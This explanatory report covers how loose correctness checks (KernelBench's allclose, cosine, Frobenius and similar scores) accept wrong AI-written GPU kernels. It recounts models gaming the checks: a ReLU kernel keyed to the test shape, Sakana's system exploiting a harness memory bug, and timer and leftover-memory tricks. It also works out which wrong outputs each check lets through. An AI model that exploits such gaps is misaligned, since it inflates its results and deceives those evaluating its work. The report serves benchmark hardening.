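# Reward hacking in AI-written GPU kernels: how loose correctness checks accept wrong implementations

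## What is a GPU kernel, and how is an AI-written one judged correct?

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in many thousands of copies at once. Each copy, called a thread, does a small part of one operation. *KernelBench*, a post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, uses the example of adding two lists of numbers. Each thread works out its own position in the list, reads the two numbers at that position, adds them, and writes the sum to the same position in the output. Neural networks use larger operations, such as matrix multiplication, normalisation and activation functions like ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). These all do arithmetic on tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and a GPU can split that arithmetic into pieces.

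Few machine-learning researchers write kernels themselves. They write in PyTorch, a Python library in which a line of code runs a ready-made kernel. This is convenient but often inefficient. One problem in the Stanford collection multiplies a tensor by a weight matrix, halves the result, sums each row and scales the sum. PyTorch runs these steps one after another and stores the intermediate results in memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a technique called fusion to combine all four steps in a single kernel, which ran about three times as fast.

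Faster kernels save money because the same few kernels run over and over on expensive machines. The Stanford post cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone uses more than half a million kilowatt-hours a day, so a 5% speedup would save about 25,000 kilowatt-hours daily if energy use falls in step with running time. Writing fast kernels also takes costly skilled labour. FlashAttention, the kernel that made the Transformer architecture efficient, arrived five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took until two years after their release.

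This is why people want to use language models for the job. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether language models can write GPU kernels. Each task is a short PyTorch file containing a reference class named Model and a function that generates inputs. The language model must write a replacement class, ModelNew, that does the same job with its own kernels, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its GPUs. The prompt allows the language model to fuse operations, change the algorithm, or leave some of the PyTorch operations as they are.

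A legitimate change of algorithm can look like skipped work. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and the reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, nearly all zeros, before multiplying. Several language models wrote kernels that instead scale each row by the corresponding diagonal entry. This gives the same answer for every possible input, and the kernels ran more than 12 times as fast. A large speedup is not by itself evidence of cheating, so someone has to check the output.

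### Why nobody asks for an exact match

The obvious check would demand that kernel and reference produce identical numbers. Correct kernels would fail it.

A computer stores a fractional number in binary scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. The mantissa has a fixed number of bits, so the hardware rounds nearly every result to the closest number it can store. The 16-bit format fp16, which has 10 mantissa bits, can store every whole number up to 2048, but just above that it can store only even ones. Suppose a program uses fp16 to add 2048 + 1 + 1 from left to right. The first addition should give 2049, which is halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048. Adding the second 1 gives 2048 again for the same reason. If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 2 + 2048 = 2050, which is exact.

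Neither program has a bug. They added the same three numbers in different orders, and in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). *CUDA-L2* (2025), which describes a system for generating matrix-multiplication kernels, gives this as its reason for not requiring identical outputs. GPU kernels often reorder sums because a fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial totals, and two good programmers will split it differently. The sums can be very long; in the example task that Ouyang and colleagues print, each output number is a sum of 131,072 products.

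How much the outputs of two correct kernels can differ depends on the number format, and four formats matter here. The bit counts for fp32, fp16 and bf16 come from *Kernel Validation*, a Zero to AI course page. The values in the gap column follow from the mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest value (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
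| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.00098 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

A number format's exponent bits set its range, and its mantissa bits set its precision. bf16 covers the same range as fp32 but has only two or three decimal digits of accuracy, while fp16 is more precise but overflows above 65,504. With TF32, tensors stay stored in fp32, and the GPU's Tensor Cores (circuits built for matrix multiplication) round the inputs to 10 mantissa bits before multiplying them. One PyTorch setting enables TF32, and *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting speedup at up to eight times on large matrix products. The paper mistakenly gives TF32 a 19-bit mantissa; 19 bits is the width of the whole number, including the sign and exponent.

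### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural-network architectures. For each problem, the harness does the following:

1. It compiles the submitted code and generates random input tensors, always of the one shape that the task prescribes.
2. It runs the reference and the kernel on the same inputs and compares the two outputs.
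3. It repeats the comparison with fresh random numbers, five sets in all. One mismatch fails the kernel.
4. It times both programs, with three warm-up runs and then 100 measured runs, and takes the mean.
5. It divides the reference's time by the kernel's time. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2×.

Over a whole set of N tasks the benchmark reports fast_p, the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds some threshold p:

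fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1[correctᵢ and speedupᵢ > p]

where 1[…] counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Correctness enters this formula only as a yes or a no. A kernel that agrees with the reference to seven digits earns no more than one that barely scrapes through, so whatever accuracy lies between the two is available to trade for speed.

The comparison in step 2 uses a PyTorch function, allclose. As *MKEvolve* (2026), a paper on a rival kernel-writing system, spells out, it checks for every element of the output that

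|kernel − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

with atol as the absolute tolerance and rtol as the relative one. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. If the reference value is 3, the kernel may be off by 0.04; if the reference value is 0.002, the kernel may be off by about 0.01, or five times the value itself (what this lets through is a subject of its own). The Stanford group called the threshold generous and meant it to be, because it wanted to leave room for changes of precision and for alternative algorithms.

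A look back at the table of formats shows how generous. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near 1 is 0.0078, so a tolerance of 0.01 is only a little more than one rounding step there. In fp32 it is more than 80,000 steps, and fp32 is the default precision for KernelBench in Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a version packaged for the UK government's evaluation software. Other checks set a separate tolerance for each format, and they do not choose the same ones:

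| Check | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (atol and rtol) | 0.001 | not given | 0.01 |
| *AutoKernel* (atol) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PyTorch's assert_close (rtol, with atol = 0.00001) | 0.0000013 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

*AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that optimises kernels by repeated search. PyTorch supplies assert_close, a stricter version of allclose, for tests, and *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) lists its defaults. For bf16, the KernelBench, AutoKernel and assert_close tolerances agree within a factor of two. For fp32 they differ widely, and the original KernelBench value is about 7,700 times PyTorch's relative default. There is no standard tolerance, and *MKEvolve* argues that there could not be one, because the right value depends on the format, the operation, the size of the tensors and the distribution of the inputs.

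A correctness check also depends on how many inputs it tries, and which ones. Ouyang and colleagues use random testing because, as they point out, no procedure can decide in general whether two programs agree on every input. To see whether five random draws were enough, they tested 100 generated kernels on 100 draws each. Fifty kernels passed every time, nineteen produced wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some draws and failed on others. This is decent evidence that five draws work as well as a hundred from the same distribution, at least for kernels that language models wrote in early 2025. It may not hold for inputs from a different distribution, which the experiment did not test.

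The distribution of test inputs varies between problems and versions. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the notes to a later release, gives the default as the standard normal, in which half of all values are negative. Zhang and colleagues describe inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so none are negative. Engineers often tune a kernel to one tensor size, and the benchmark's designers chose a single fixed shape to reward that.

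### Wrong functions, borrowed work and broken harnesses

A reward hack is a way to score well on a measure without doing the task that the measure stands for. It need not be intentional. In kernel writing, the term covers several different things, and most of the confusion in public discussion comes from treating them as the same.

This report calls a kernel a near-miss implementation if it computes a different function from the reference but its output on the tested inputs is close enough for the check to accept it. For example, when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a ReLU kernel, it wrote code that checks the shape of the input and, if that matches the test, returns the input unchanged. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and the test inputs contained no negative ones, so the harness recorded a correct kernel with a speedup of 374×. Some near-misses are ordinary bugs that gain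 no speed, and these are false accepts but not hacks in any meaningful sense.

A submission can also produce correct output without doing the assignment, which was to write a kernel. The notes to KernelBench v0.1 list submissions that contain no CUDA code and simply call PyTorch or cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, and others that contain a real CUDA kernel but never call it. Their output is right for every input because PyTorch or cuBLAS computed it. It isn't always clear which submissions fail the assignment, because the KernelBench prompt allows a language model to leave some operations in PyTorch.

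The code can also attack the harness or the timer. In one example on the same list, the kernel does nothing, but its output tensor happens to occupy memory that still holds the reference's answer, so the harness compares that answer with itself. In another, the computation runs on one CUDA stream (a queue of work for the GPU) while the timer measures a different one and stops too early.

Better harness code can prevent leaked answers and manipulated timers, and a search of the source can find calls to PyTorch. Neither catches a near-miss implementation, because the harness runs as designed and the kernel is real. The fault is in which outputs the check counts as equal and which inputs it tries.

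The problem became widely known after an AI system exploited the harness that tested its kernels. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced a system in which language models translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels, then mutate and recombine the fastest ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381× for one kind of normalisation and 147× for one kind of matrix product, with a median of 1.34× over all 250 tasks. The team also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which others later audited. Outside analysts could not verify the speedups. Within days the company conceded that some of its kernels had never faced a real correctness check, because the system had found a memory exploit in the harness. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the statement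 in an update of 24 February. Jack Clark's widely read newsletter, Import AI (2025), reported the story the same day.

A tighter tolerance would not have helped in those cases, because the output being compared was not the kernel's own. Sakana AI's statement also mentioned exploits in the benchmark's tasks, rather than its code, and these remained after the harness was repaired. In the company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a rebuilt system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks they judged contaminated. Some of the kernels for the excluded tasks showed speedups of 50× to 120× and had passed KernelBench's correctness check.

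## What do tolerance and cosine-similarity checks measure, and which errors do they let through?

A correctness check reduces two large arrays of numbers to a yes or a no, and its formula determines which mistakes can pass. The most common formula is allclose. Sarkar (2026) notes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that KernelBench, TritonBench and GEAK all use checks of this kind on a few inputs of one fixed shape. Engineers who work with 8-bit arithmetic often use a single score for the whole output instead, such as cosine similarity, which lets through quite different errors.

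### The two terms of allclose

A tolerance check allows each output element an error of up to atol + rtol × |reference|. The two terms are equal when |reference| = atol/rtol, which is 1 with KernelBench's original settings. Most of the allowance comes from atol below that size and from rtol above it. For a reference value of 100, the output may be off by 1.01, nearly all of it from rtol, while for a value near zero the allowance is almost entirely atol.

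The tolerance has two terms because correct kernels make two sorts of error. Rounding a result to the nearest number that the format can store introduces an error proportional to the result, and rtol covers that. *MKEvolve* reports a largest bf16 error of between 0.47 and 0.50 for a product of two 1024 × 1024 matrices filled with standard normal numbers. The largest outputs of such a product are around 160, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1 apart, so rounding alone can produce an error of 0.5, or about 0.3%.

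The other sort comes from cancellation. Each output of that product is a sum of 1,024 terms, some positive and some negative, and the rounding errors depend on the size of the terms rather than the total. In fp32 the average error was about 0.000013. That is negligible for a typical output of 32, but among a million outputs a few fall within 0.0001 of zero, and for them the same error is 13% or more. In *CANN Bench*, a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason not to rely on relative error alone, since a correct kernel can have an arbitrarily large relative error where two nearly equal quantities are subtracted. Allowing a small absolute error as well fixes this.

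The problem with atol is that it stays fixed while the scale of the outputs varies. When *MKEvolve* drew matrix entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01, a correct fp32 kernel was off by at most 0.000000026. With standard deviation 10, the same operation had errors of up to 0.028, a million times larger. Outputs in the first case are typically about 0.003, so an atol of 0.01 is three times their size. Errors also depend on the operation. Correct fp32 softmax kernels had errors below 0.00000001, because softmax turns each row into many small fractions that sum to 1, while correct convolution kernels had errors up to 0.001. An atol of 0.01 is therefore ten times the largest error from a correct convolution kernel, but more than a million times the error from a correct softmax kernel, so a softmax kernel whose outputs are 384 times too large can pass.

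The bound also doesn't restrict the direction of the errors. Rounding errors can be positive or negative, so they mostly cancel when a later layer adds them up. A kernel that adds 0.01 to every output passes under KernelBench's original settings, whatever the outputs are, but its errors do not cancel. If the next layer sums 4,096 of those outputs, the total is off by 41, whereas errors of the same size with random signs would typically put it off by 0.64. A kernel that multiplies every output by 1.01 also passes on every input, and fifty such layers in a row would inflate the signal by 64% unless a normalisation layer in between removed the excess.

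*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug that produces this kind of one-sided error. An AI agent had to write a kernel that averages the exponentials of its inputs. GPU kernels process data in fixed-size blocks, so the last block is usually partly empty, and this kernel filled the empty places with zeros before taking exponentials. Since e⁰ = 1, every empty place added 1 to the sum. The benchmark's check rejected the kernel, but whether a tolerance catches the bug depends on the tensor's size. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, so the right answer is about 1.65, and the block size is 1,024. With 1,100 inputs, there are 948 empty places and the average is 0.86 too high. With a million inputs, there are only 448 empty places and the average is 0.00045 too high, about a sixtieth of what KernelBench's original tolerance allows.

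The allclose check rejects a kernel if even a single element out of ten million is outside tolerance, which is why people who work with 8-bit numbers often stop using it.

### Why engineers score the whole tensor at once

Quantisation means storing numbers in very few bits, usually with a scale factor shared by a group of numbers. The common 8-bit format fp8 E4M3 has three mantissa bits, so the next number after 1 is 1.125. Rounding to this format can change a value by up to about 6%, though the change is typically nearer 2.5%. When a kernel multiplies two such numbers, the errors combine to about 3.5%. When it adds up thousands of random products with random errors, the sum of the errors grows at the same rate as the sum of the products, so the output as a whole is still off by about 3.5%.

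The errors are about as large on small outputs as on large ones, so an overall error of 3.5% can still leave small outputs badly wrong. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the tests for DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library of matrix-multiplication kernels. One test multiplies matrices of standard normal numbers, and each output is a sum of 7,168 products. Typical outputs are about 85 in size and typical errors about 3. Roughly one output in a hundred lies between −1 and 1, where an error of 3 is several times the right answer. For the correct kernel to pass an allclose test on all 8.7 million outputs of the larger test cases, atol would have to be about 16, nearly a fifth of a typical output, and a test that loose would also accept many wrong results.

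Some projects loosen the tolerance anyway. Qodo's copy of a test from DeepSpeed, a library for training and running large models, uses allclose with rtol set to 0.48 for bf16, so a kernel could return outputs nearly 50% too large and still pass. Gao and colleagues list provisional limits for fp8 outputs, not yet in force on their leaderboard, that allow a relative error of up to 1.25 for any element but require the average to stay below 0.125. Returning zero in place of a nonzero value gives a relative error of 1, so nearly an eighth of the outputs could be wrongly set to zero if the rest were correct.

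Another remedy is to divide every error by the largest value in the expected tensor instead of by the element's own value, as a comparison function in the software kit for Amazon's AI chips does. This avoids false failures near zero, as AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines* explains, but if the largest expected value is 100, an rtol of 0.01 lets an element whose true value is 0.1 be off by 1. In module tests, the guidelines use the function only to log discrepancies, so a failed comparison does not fail the test.

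Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of reference. DeepGEMM's kernel receives inputs that are already in fp8, but the test compares its output with a bf16 product of the inputs as they were before fp8 rounding, so the measured error includes rounding that happened before the kernel ran. A reference that multiplied the same fp8 values would agree far more closely with the kernel, making an element-wise test practical again. This works less well when the kernel does the quantising itself. Two correct kernels may compute slightly different scale factors and round a borderline value in opposite directions, and one rounding step in an 8-bit format is large.

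### What a cosine threshold permits

Treat the reference output as one long list of numbers y, and the kernel's output as another list x. The length of a list, written |y|, is the square root of the sum of its squares. The cosine similarity is

cosine = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

where x · y multiplies the lists element by element and adds up the products. Now write x = y + e, where e is the error. If e has nothing to do with y, as with rounding noise, then in a large tensor the products of their elements cancel and e · y is close to zero. Geometrically, the error is at right angles to the true output. Let its length be r times |y|. Then x · y = |y|², Pythagoras gives |x| = |y| √(1 + r²), and

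cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A threshold of c accepts any r up to √(1/c² − 1). A threshold of 0.99 therefore accepts errors of up to 14%, 0.95 accepts up to 33%, and 0.90 accepts up to 48%. For small r the cosine is about 1 − r²/2, so a 14% error lowers it by only about 0.01. Limiting the error to 4.5% requires a threshold of 0.999.

Skipped work is cheap on this scale too. Suppose all elements of y have the same size and the kernel sets a fraction f of them to zero. Then x · y = (1 − f)|y|² and |x| = √(1 − f) |y|, so

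cosine = √(1 − f)

and a threshold c accepts f up to 1 − c². That comes to 2% of the elements at 0.99, just under 10% at 0.95 and 19% at 0.90. Real outputs are not all the same size, and what counts is the share of the sum of squares that goes missing. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, a kernel could zero the smallest third of them and still score 0.99, or the smallest two thirds and score 0.90. It would need to know which outputs are going to be small, which is sometimes easy (a masked or padded region, say) and often not.

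The worst gap in cosine similarity is that it ignores scale. If x is y multiplied by any positive constant, the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A kernel that omits the division by the square root of the head dimension in the last step, or returns a sum where the task requires a mean, scores exactly 1.

A simple alternative is the relative Frobenius error, the length of the error divided by the length of the true output:

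|x − y| / |y|

For an error at right angles to y, this equals r, so a limit of 0.05 means 5%. Multiplying the output by 1.1 gives a relative Frobenius error of 0.1, and zeroing a fraction f of the elements gives √f when all elements have equal magnitude. The table shows the largest error that each check accepts for a tensor of a million outputs, each either 1 or −1.

| Error | allclose, atol = rtol = 0.01 | Cosine at least 0.99 | Cosine at least 0.95 | Cosine at least 0.90 | Relative Frobenius error at most 0.05 |
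|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized error on every output, random sign | 2% | 14% | 33% | 48% | 5% |
| Share of outputs set to zero | none | 2.0% | 9.8% | 19% | 0.25% |
| All outputs multiplied by one factor | 0.98 to 1.02 | any positive factor | any positive factor | any positive factor | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| A single output wrong by | 0.02 | about 140 | about 330 | about 480 | about 50 |

The bottom row shows that a score computed over the whole tensor can miss a large error in a single element. One output among a million can be wrongly computed as 50 times the size of its neighbours without pushing the relative Frobenius error past 0.05, because the error is divided by the norm of all million outputs. If a model picks the largest of its outputs, that one element could decide the answer.

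### How libraries use these scores

The relative Frobenius error is quite common in kernel tests, though under other names. The DeepGEMM tests use a function called calc_diff and require the result to be below 0.001 for fp8. The same name and limit appear in a test for TVM, a machine-learning compiler from the Apache Software Foundation, where the code defines calc_diff as

1 − 2(x · y) / (|x|² + |y|²)

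The calc_diff expression resembles a cosine, but its denominator makes it depend on scale. It equals |x − y|² / (|x|² + |y|²), which is about half the square of the relative Frobenius error. A limit of 0.001 accepts an error of up to 4.5% at right angles to the correct output, or a uniform scaling between about 0.956 and 1.046. By the rough arithmetic above, a correct fp8 kernel should score about 0.0006, so the limit leaves little room for further error. For bf16, tests in the Hugging Face copy of DeepGEMM set the limit at 0.00001, which corresponds to an error of about 0.45%.

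These limits are sensible for catching an engineer's mistakes, but nobody seems to have thought them complete. A programmer left the comment "TODO: make a stronger test" above one of the checks in the DeepGEMM file. The TVM test sets an rtol and an atol for each number format but never uses them. The Rust package ferrum_testkit, modelled on the tests for the llama.cpp inference program, uses the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the reference, which is the square of the relative Frobenius error. Its fp32 limit of 0.0000001 therefore allows a relative Frobenius error of about 0.03%.

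Cosine thresholds appear mostly around chips other than NVIDIA's. Huawei's *Computation Accuracy Evaluation Indicators* recommends a cosine above 0.99 and a relative Euclidean distance, equivalent to the relative Frobenius error, below 0.05. The distance limit makes the cosine limit redundant. If the error is at most 5% of the true output's length, the sine of the angle between the two outputs is at most 0.05, so the cosine is at least 0.9987. An engineer who checked only the cosine could accept errors that the distance limit would reject. A test kit for Huawei's chips allows this. Its documentation, GitCode's *Result Analysis*, offers cosine similarity with a tolerance of 0.01 as a standalone comparison method, though not as the default.

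Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each tensor's mean, as the formula in PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.regression.pearson_correlation* shows. A kernel therefore still scores a perfect 1 if it adds the same constant to every correct output, multiplies them all by the same positive factor, or does both.

When engineers at the speech company Smallest AI moved a text-to-speech model to chips from Tenstorrent, a maker of AI accelerators, they found that Pearson correlation could miss audible errors and also drop sharply over harmless differences. Ranjith, Mandloi and Kamath (2026) report in *Rewriting TTS Inference Economics* that one layer had a correlation that rounded to 1.0, yet running it at reduced precision audibly damaged the speech. The engineers took more than a month to find this layer because they had started with the layers that scored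 worse. The whole model, run on a GPU and on a CPU with identical weights, gave outputs that sounded equally good despite a correlation of only 0.72.

The layer's relative error was also very small, so Pearson correlation's insensitivity to scale and shift does not explain the fault. The model refines its output over many steps, and small errors can build up in ways that checking a single layer would not reveal. The paper gives no listening-test figures for either episode, and its authors work for the company whose product it describes. Still, this episode suggests that no one of these scores should be treated as a measure of the final output's quality.

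The weakness of cosine similarity follows from its mathematics, and none of these sources documents an AI agent exploiting a check that used it alone. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because the benchmarks on which agents compete mostly use allclose, which gives agents few chances to exploit a cosine-only check.

### Cosine with extra limits

KernelBenchX does put a cosine threshold in front of AI-written kernels, but not by itself. Six of its 176 tasks involve quantisation, either with 8-bit weights and activations or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. A kernel for one of these tasks must meet three limits at once, with the exact values depending on the task:

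- cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to 0.95;
- L1 relative error of at most 0.05 to 0.10;
- root-mean-square error (RMSE) of at most 0.10 to 0.15.

L1 relative error most naturally means the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute reference values. If so, it catches the scale errors that cosine similarity misses, because an output that is 10% too large has an L1 relative error of 0.10, and one that is twice too large has an error of 1. If outputs and errors are both normally distributed, the L1 relative error equals the relative noise level r, so the permitted noise falls from between 33% and 48% to between 5% and 10%. A kernel with 10% noise still has a cosine similarity of 0.995, so for errors spread over the whole tensor, the cosine limit rejects almost nothing that the L1 limit accepts.

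Cosine similarity is useful when the error is concentrated in a few outputs. If a million outputs should each have size 1 and one is wrong by 50,000, the L1 relative error is only 0.05, but the cosine similarity drops to about 0.02.

When inputs contain outliers, the L1 limit instead catches errors that cosine similarity misses. KernelBenchX runs every task a second time with about one input in a thousand multiplied by 50. If the operation handles each value separately and roughly preserves its size, the outliers make up 71% of the sum of squares. A kernel could then compute them correctly, return zero for two thirds of the ordinary values and still reach a cosine similarity of 0.90. The outliers make up only about 5% of the sum of absolute values, so the same kernel has an L1 relative error of more than 0.6, well over the limit.

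Unlike the other limits, the RMSE limit is absolute, like atol. For outputs of typical size 1, it rejects a kernel that zeroes more than 1% to 2.25% of them, whereas the L1 limit alone would allow 5% to 10%. For outputs of typical size 0.01, it is too loose to catch meaningful errors. For outputs of typical size 85, it requires accuracy better than 0.2%, which 8-bit arithmetic can hardly achieve.

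None of the 30 attempts (five systems on six tasks) passed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to language models misunderstanding how quantised arithmetic works, since many of the kernels compiled. With no passes there can be no false accepts, so the result doesn't test how well the three limits would stop a capable agent looking for a way around them.

### Letting a few elements be wrong

Du, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AKG Kernel Agent*, a kernel-writing system from Huawei and Hunan University, keep the element-by-element comparison and relax the demand that every element pass. Their check computes a relative error for each output, or an absolute error where the reference is close to zero. It then counts the outputs whose error exceeds a threshold τ and accepts the kernel if

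(number of outputs with error above τ) / (number of outputs) ≤ τ

The threshold is 0.004 for fp16 and 0.001 for fp32. The same number is used for both purposes, though there is no mathematical reason it has to be. For ordinary errors, the rule is much stricter than KernelBench's original tolerance. An fp32 kernel whose outputs are all 1% too large fails on almost every element, whereas allclose at 0.01 would accept it. The rule also no longer rejects correct kernels for large relative errors on a handful of near-zero outputs.

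The rule does not limit how wrong the excused elements may be, so in an fp32 tensor of a million outputs, a thousand can hold any value. Kernel bugs often affect only a small share of the outputs, because the hard code to write is for the edges, where the tensor does not divide evenly into blocks. For a 4096 × 4096 output, a kernel could leave the last four rows unwritten in fp32, or the last sixteen in fp16, and pass. allclose would reject both unless the missing values were tiny or the leftover memory happened to match. A cosine threshold of 0.99 would accept both if the unwritten rows held zeros.

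CANN Bench also makes allowances for near-zero outputs, but it still caps the errors. The average relative error must stay below a limit set by the number format, about 0.00012 for fp32. A kernel fails if any ordinary-sized output has an error more than ten times that limit. Where the output is tiny or the result of cancellation, the kernel may have at most twice as many errors of that size as a CPU run at the same precision. A kernel that returned four rows of garbage in place of ordinary values would fail this check.

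The choice of rule also affects what a published score means. Du and colleagues report that their system solved all 100 single-operation KernelBench tasks in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels, with four attempts at each. They counted a task as solved if at most one output in a thousand, or one in 250 for fp16, was off by more than the threshold, so their score is not equivalent to one from KernelBench's own harness.

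## How can a kernel pass while doing almost none of the work?

A kernel can return a tensor of zeros with almost no computation, and on some KernelBench problems this passes the correctness check. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested an all-zero output on the first 60 single-operation problems. It satisfied allclose on four of them at the bf16 tolerance and on two at the fp32 tolerance. The correct outputs of those problems are so close to zero that the check cannot distinguish them from zeros.

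### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

KernelBench now sets its tolerance by number format, 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for bf16, and uses the same number for absolute tolerance (atol) and relative tolerance (rtol). If a kernel returns zero, its error is |reference|, so it passes wherever |reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|. At a tolerance of 0.01, zero passes for any reference value with a magnitude up to about 0.0101, and the relative term accounts for only 0.0001 of that limit.

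| Problem | Largest correct output | Do zeros pass at 0.0001 (fp32)? | Do zeros pass at 0.01 (bf16)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum along one dimension | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Softmax replaces each number x in a row with eˣ and divides by the row's total, so the outputs of a row sum to 1. A row in the KernelBench problem has 393,216 elements, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The bf16 tolerance is nearly four thousand times larger. Frobenius normalisation divides every element by the square root of the whole tensor's sum of squares, and L2 normalisation does the same along one dimension, so both sets of outputs shrink as the tensor grows. In the minimum problem, the outputs are small because the smallest of thousands of random numbers between 0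 and 1 is nearly always close to 0. Including negative numbers in the test inputs would fix this.

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) independently found that an all-zero softmax passes every official trial. They also measured how the largest relative error that the 0.01 tolerance can miss grows with row length, from 39% at 64 elements to about 2,500 times the correct value at 393,216. For inputs between 0 and 1, the largest output in a row of n elements is about 1.58/n, which falls below 0.01 once n reaches about 160. So zeros pass at ordinary row lengths, and the KernelBench problem is an extreme case.

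The same paper compares softmax with log-softmax, which does the same calculation and then takes the logarithm. The researchers planted small faults in correct kernels, and the tolerance hid 28 of them for softmax and 9 for log-softmax. The logarithm of 0.0000025 is about −13, so an all-zero output is off by about 13, while allclose permits only about 0.14. A kernel therefore has to do the calculation to pass the log-softmax test, though the test is still fairly loose, since an error of 0.14 in the logarithm means a probability 15% too large.

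### Two softmax kernels that passed

Agarwal and colleagues found the weakness because two of their own AI-written kernels had passed the check as a result of it. The first applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 elements instead of to whole rows. Each chunk summed to 1, so each row of 384 chunks summed to 384. Every output was about 384 times too large, but the typical output was only 0.001, a tenth of the bf16 tolerance. At the fp32 tolerance, the check would have rejected this kernel but still accepted an output of all zeros, because zeros are closer to the right answer.

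The harness scored the chunked kernel at 1.741×. A correct kernel must sum the exponentials of the whole row before it can write any output. A row this long does not fit in the fast memory available to one block of threads, so the kernel normally has to read it more than once. The chunked version reads 1,024 numbers, sums their exponentials and writes its results without including the rest of the row in the sum. It looks like a reasonable optimisation, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result.

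A cosine threshold would not have caught it either. Each output is the correct value multiplied by the row's total and divided by the chunk's total. If all 384 chunks had the same total, that factor would be 384 everywhere and the cosine similarity would be exactly 1. With inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the chunk totals vary by only about 0.9%, so the cosine is about 0.99996. The relative Frobenius error is about 383, far above the 0.02 that Agarwal and colleagues now permit. For an all-zero output, the relative Frobenius error is 1 and the cosine is undefined, because a list of zeros has no direction. PyTorch's cosine function returns 0 in that case, so a cosine check would reject that output.

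The second kernel scored 283×. It wrote 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026. Both figures are consistent with a kernel that filled only one block of 1,024 elements in each row of 393,216, since that block is 0.26% of the row.

The researchers investigated the kernel only because no correct kernel could be that fast. The input and output each hold 1.6 billion numbers, or 3.2 gigabytes in bf16. Reading the input and writing the output takes about 4.3 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes a second, the speed the paper treats as achievable on its A100 chips. A kernel that did both could be 283× faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took more than a second. KernelBench's single-operation problems were sized to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on the H100, a newer chip.

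KernelBench's search for forbidden library calls flagged neither kernel, because neither contained any. Checking that softmax rows sum to 1 would have caught both. Measuring how much of the output each kernel wrote would have caught the 283× kernel but not the chunked one, which filled every position.

### Errors that average out

Even when an output is well above the tolerance, checking it may reveal little about how the kernel computed it. The correct output for KernelBench's hinge-loss problem is a single number near 1. Hinge loss scores a classifier's predictions against targets of +1 or −1 by calculating 1 − prediction × target, replacing any negative result with zero, and averaging the results. The predictions form a 32,768 × 32,768 table, but there are only 32,768 targets, and PyTorch's rules match each target to a column. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote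 a kernel that matches each target to a row instead. Zhang and colleagues report that this kernel passed the standard test and all four of their hidden input distributions, and ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

About half of the 1.07 billion terms in this kernel's sum use a target of the wrong sign. Under the standard inputs, a term averages 0.5 when the target is +1 and 1.5 when it is −1, so a wrong sign changes a single term substantially. But the kernel uses every target exactly 32,768 times, as the reference does, so both sums contain the same number of each sign and differ only in which predictions are paired with which sign. Because the predictions are random and independent of the targets, these differences nearly cancel over a billion terms. The typical gap between the two averages is √(1/6)/32,768, or about 0.00001. With atol and rtol both at 0.001, Zhang and colleagues allow about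 0.002.

The kernel would still pass with more random draws. It would also pass if the inputs were multiplied by 3 or had their signs flipped, as in the hidden tests, because the predictions would still be unrelated to the targets. It would fail on the kind of data people use hinge loss for. If every prediction had the same sign as its target and a random size between 0 and 1, the correct loss would be about 0.5, but this kernel would return about 1.

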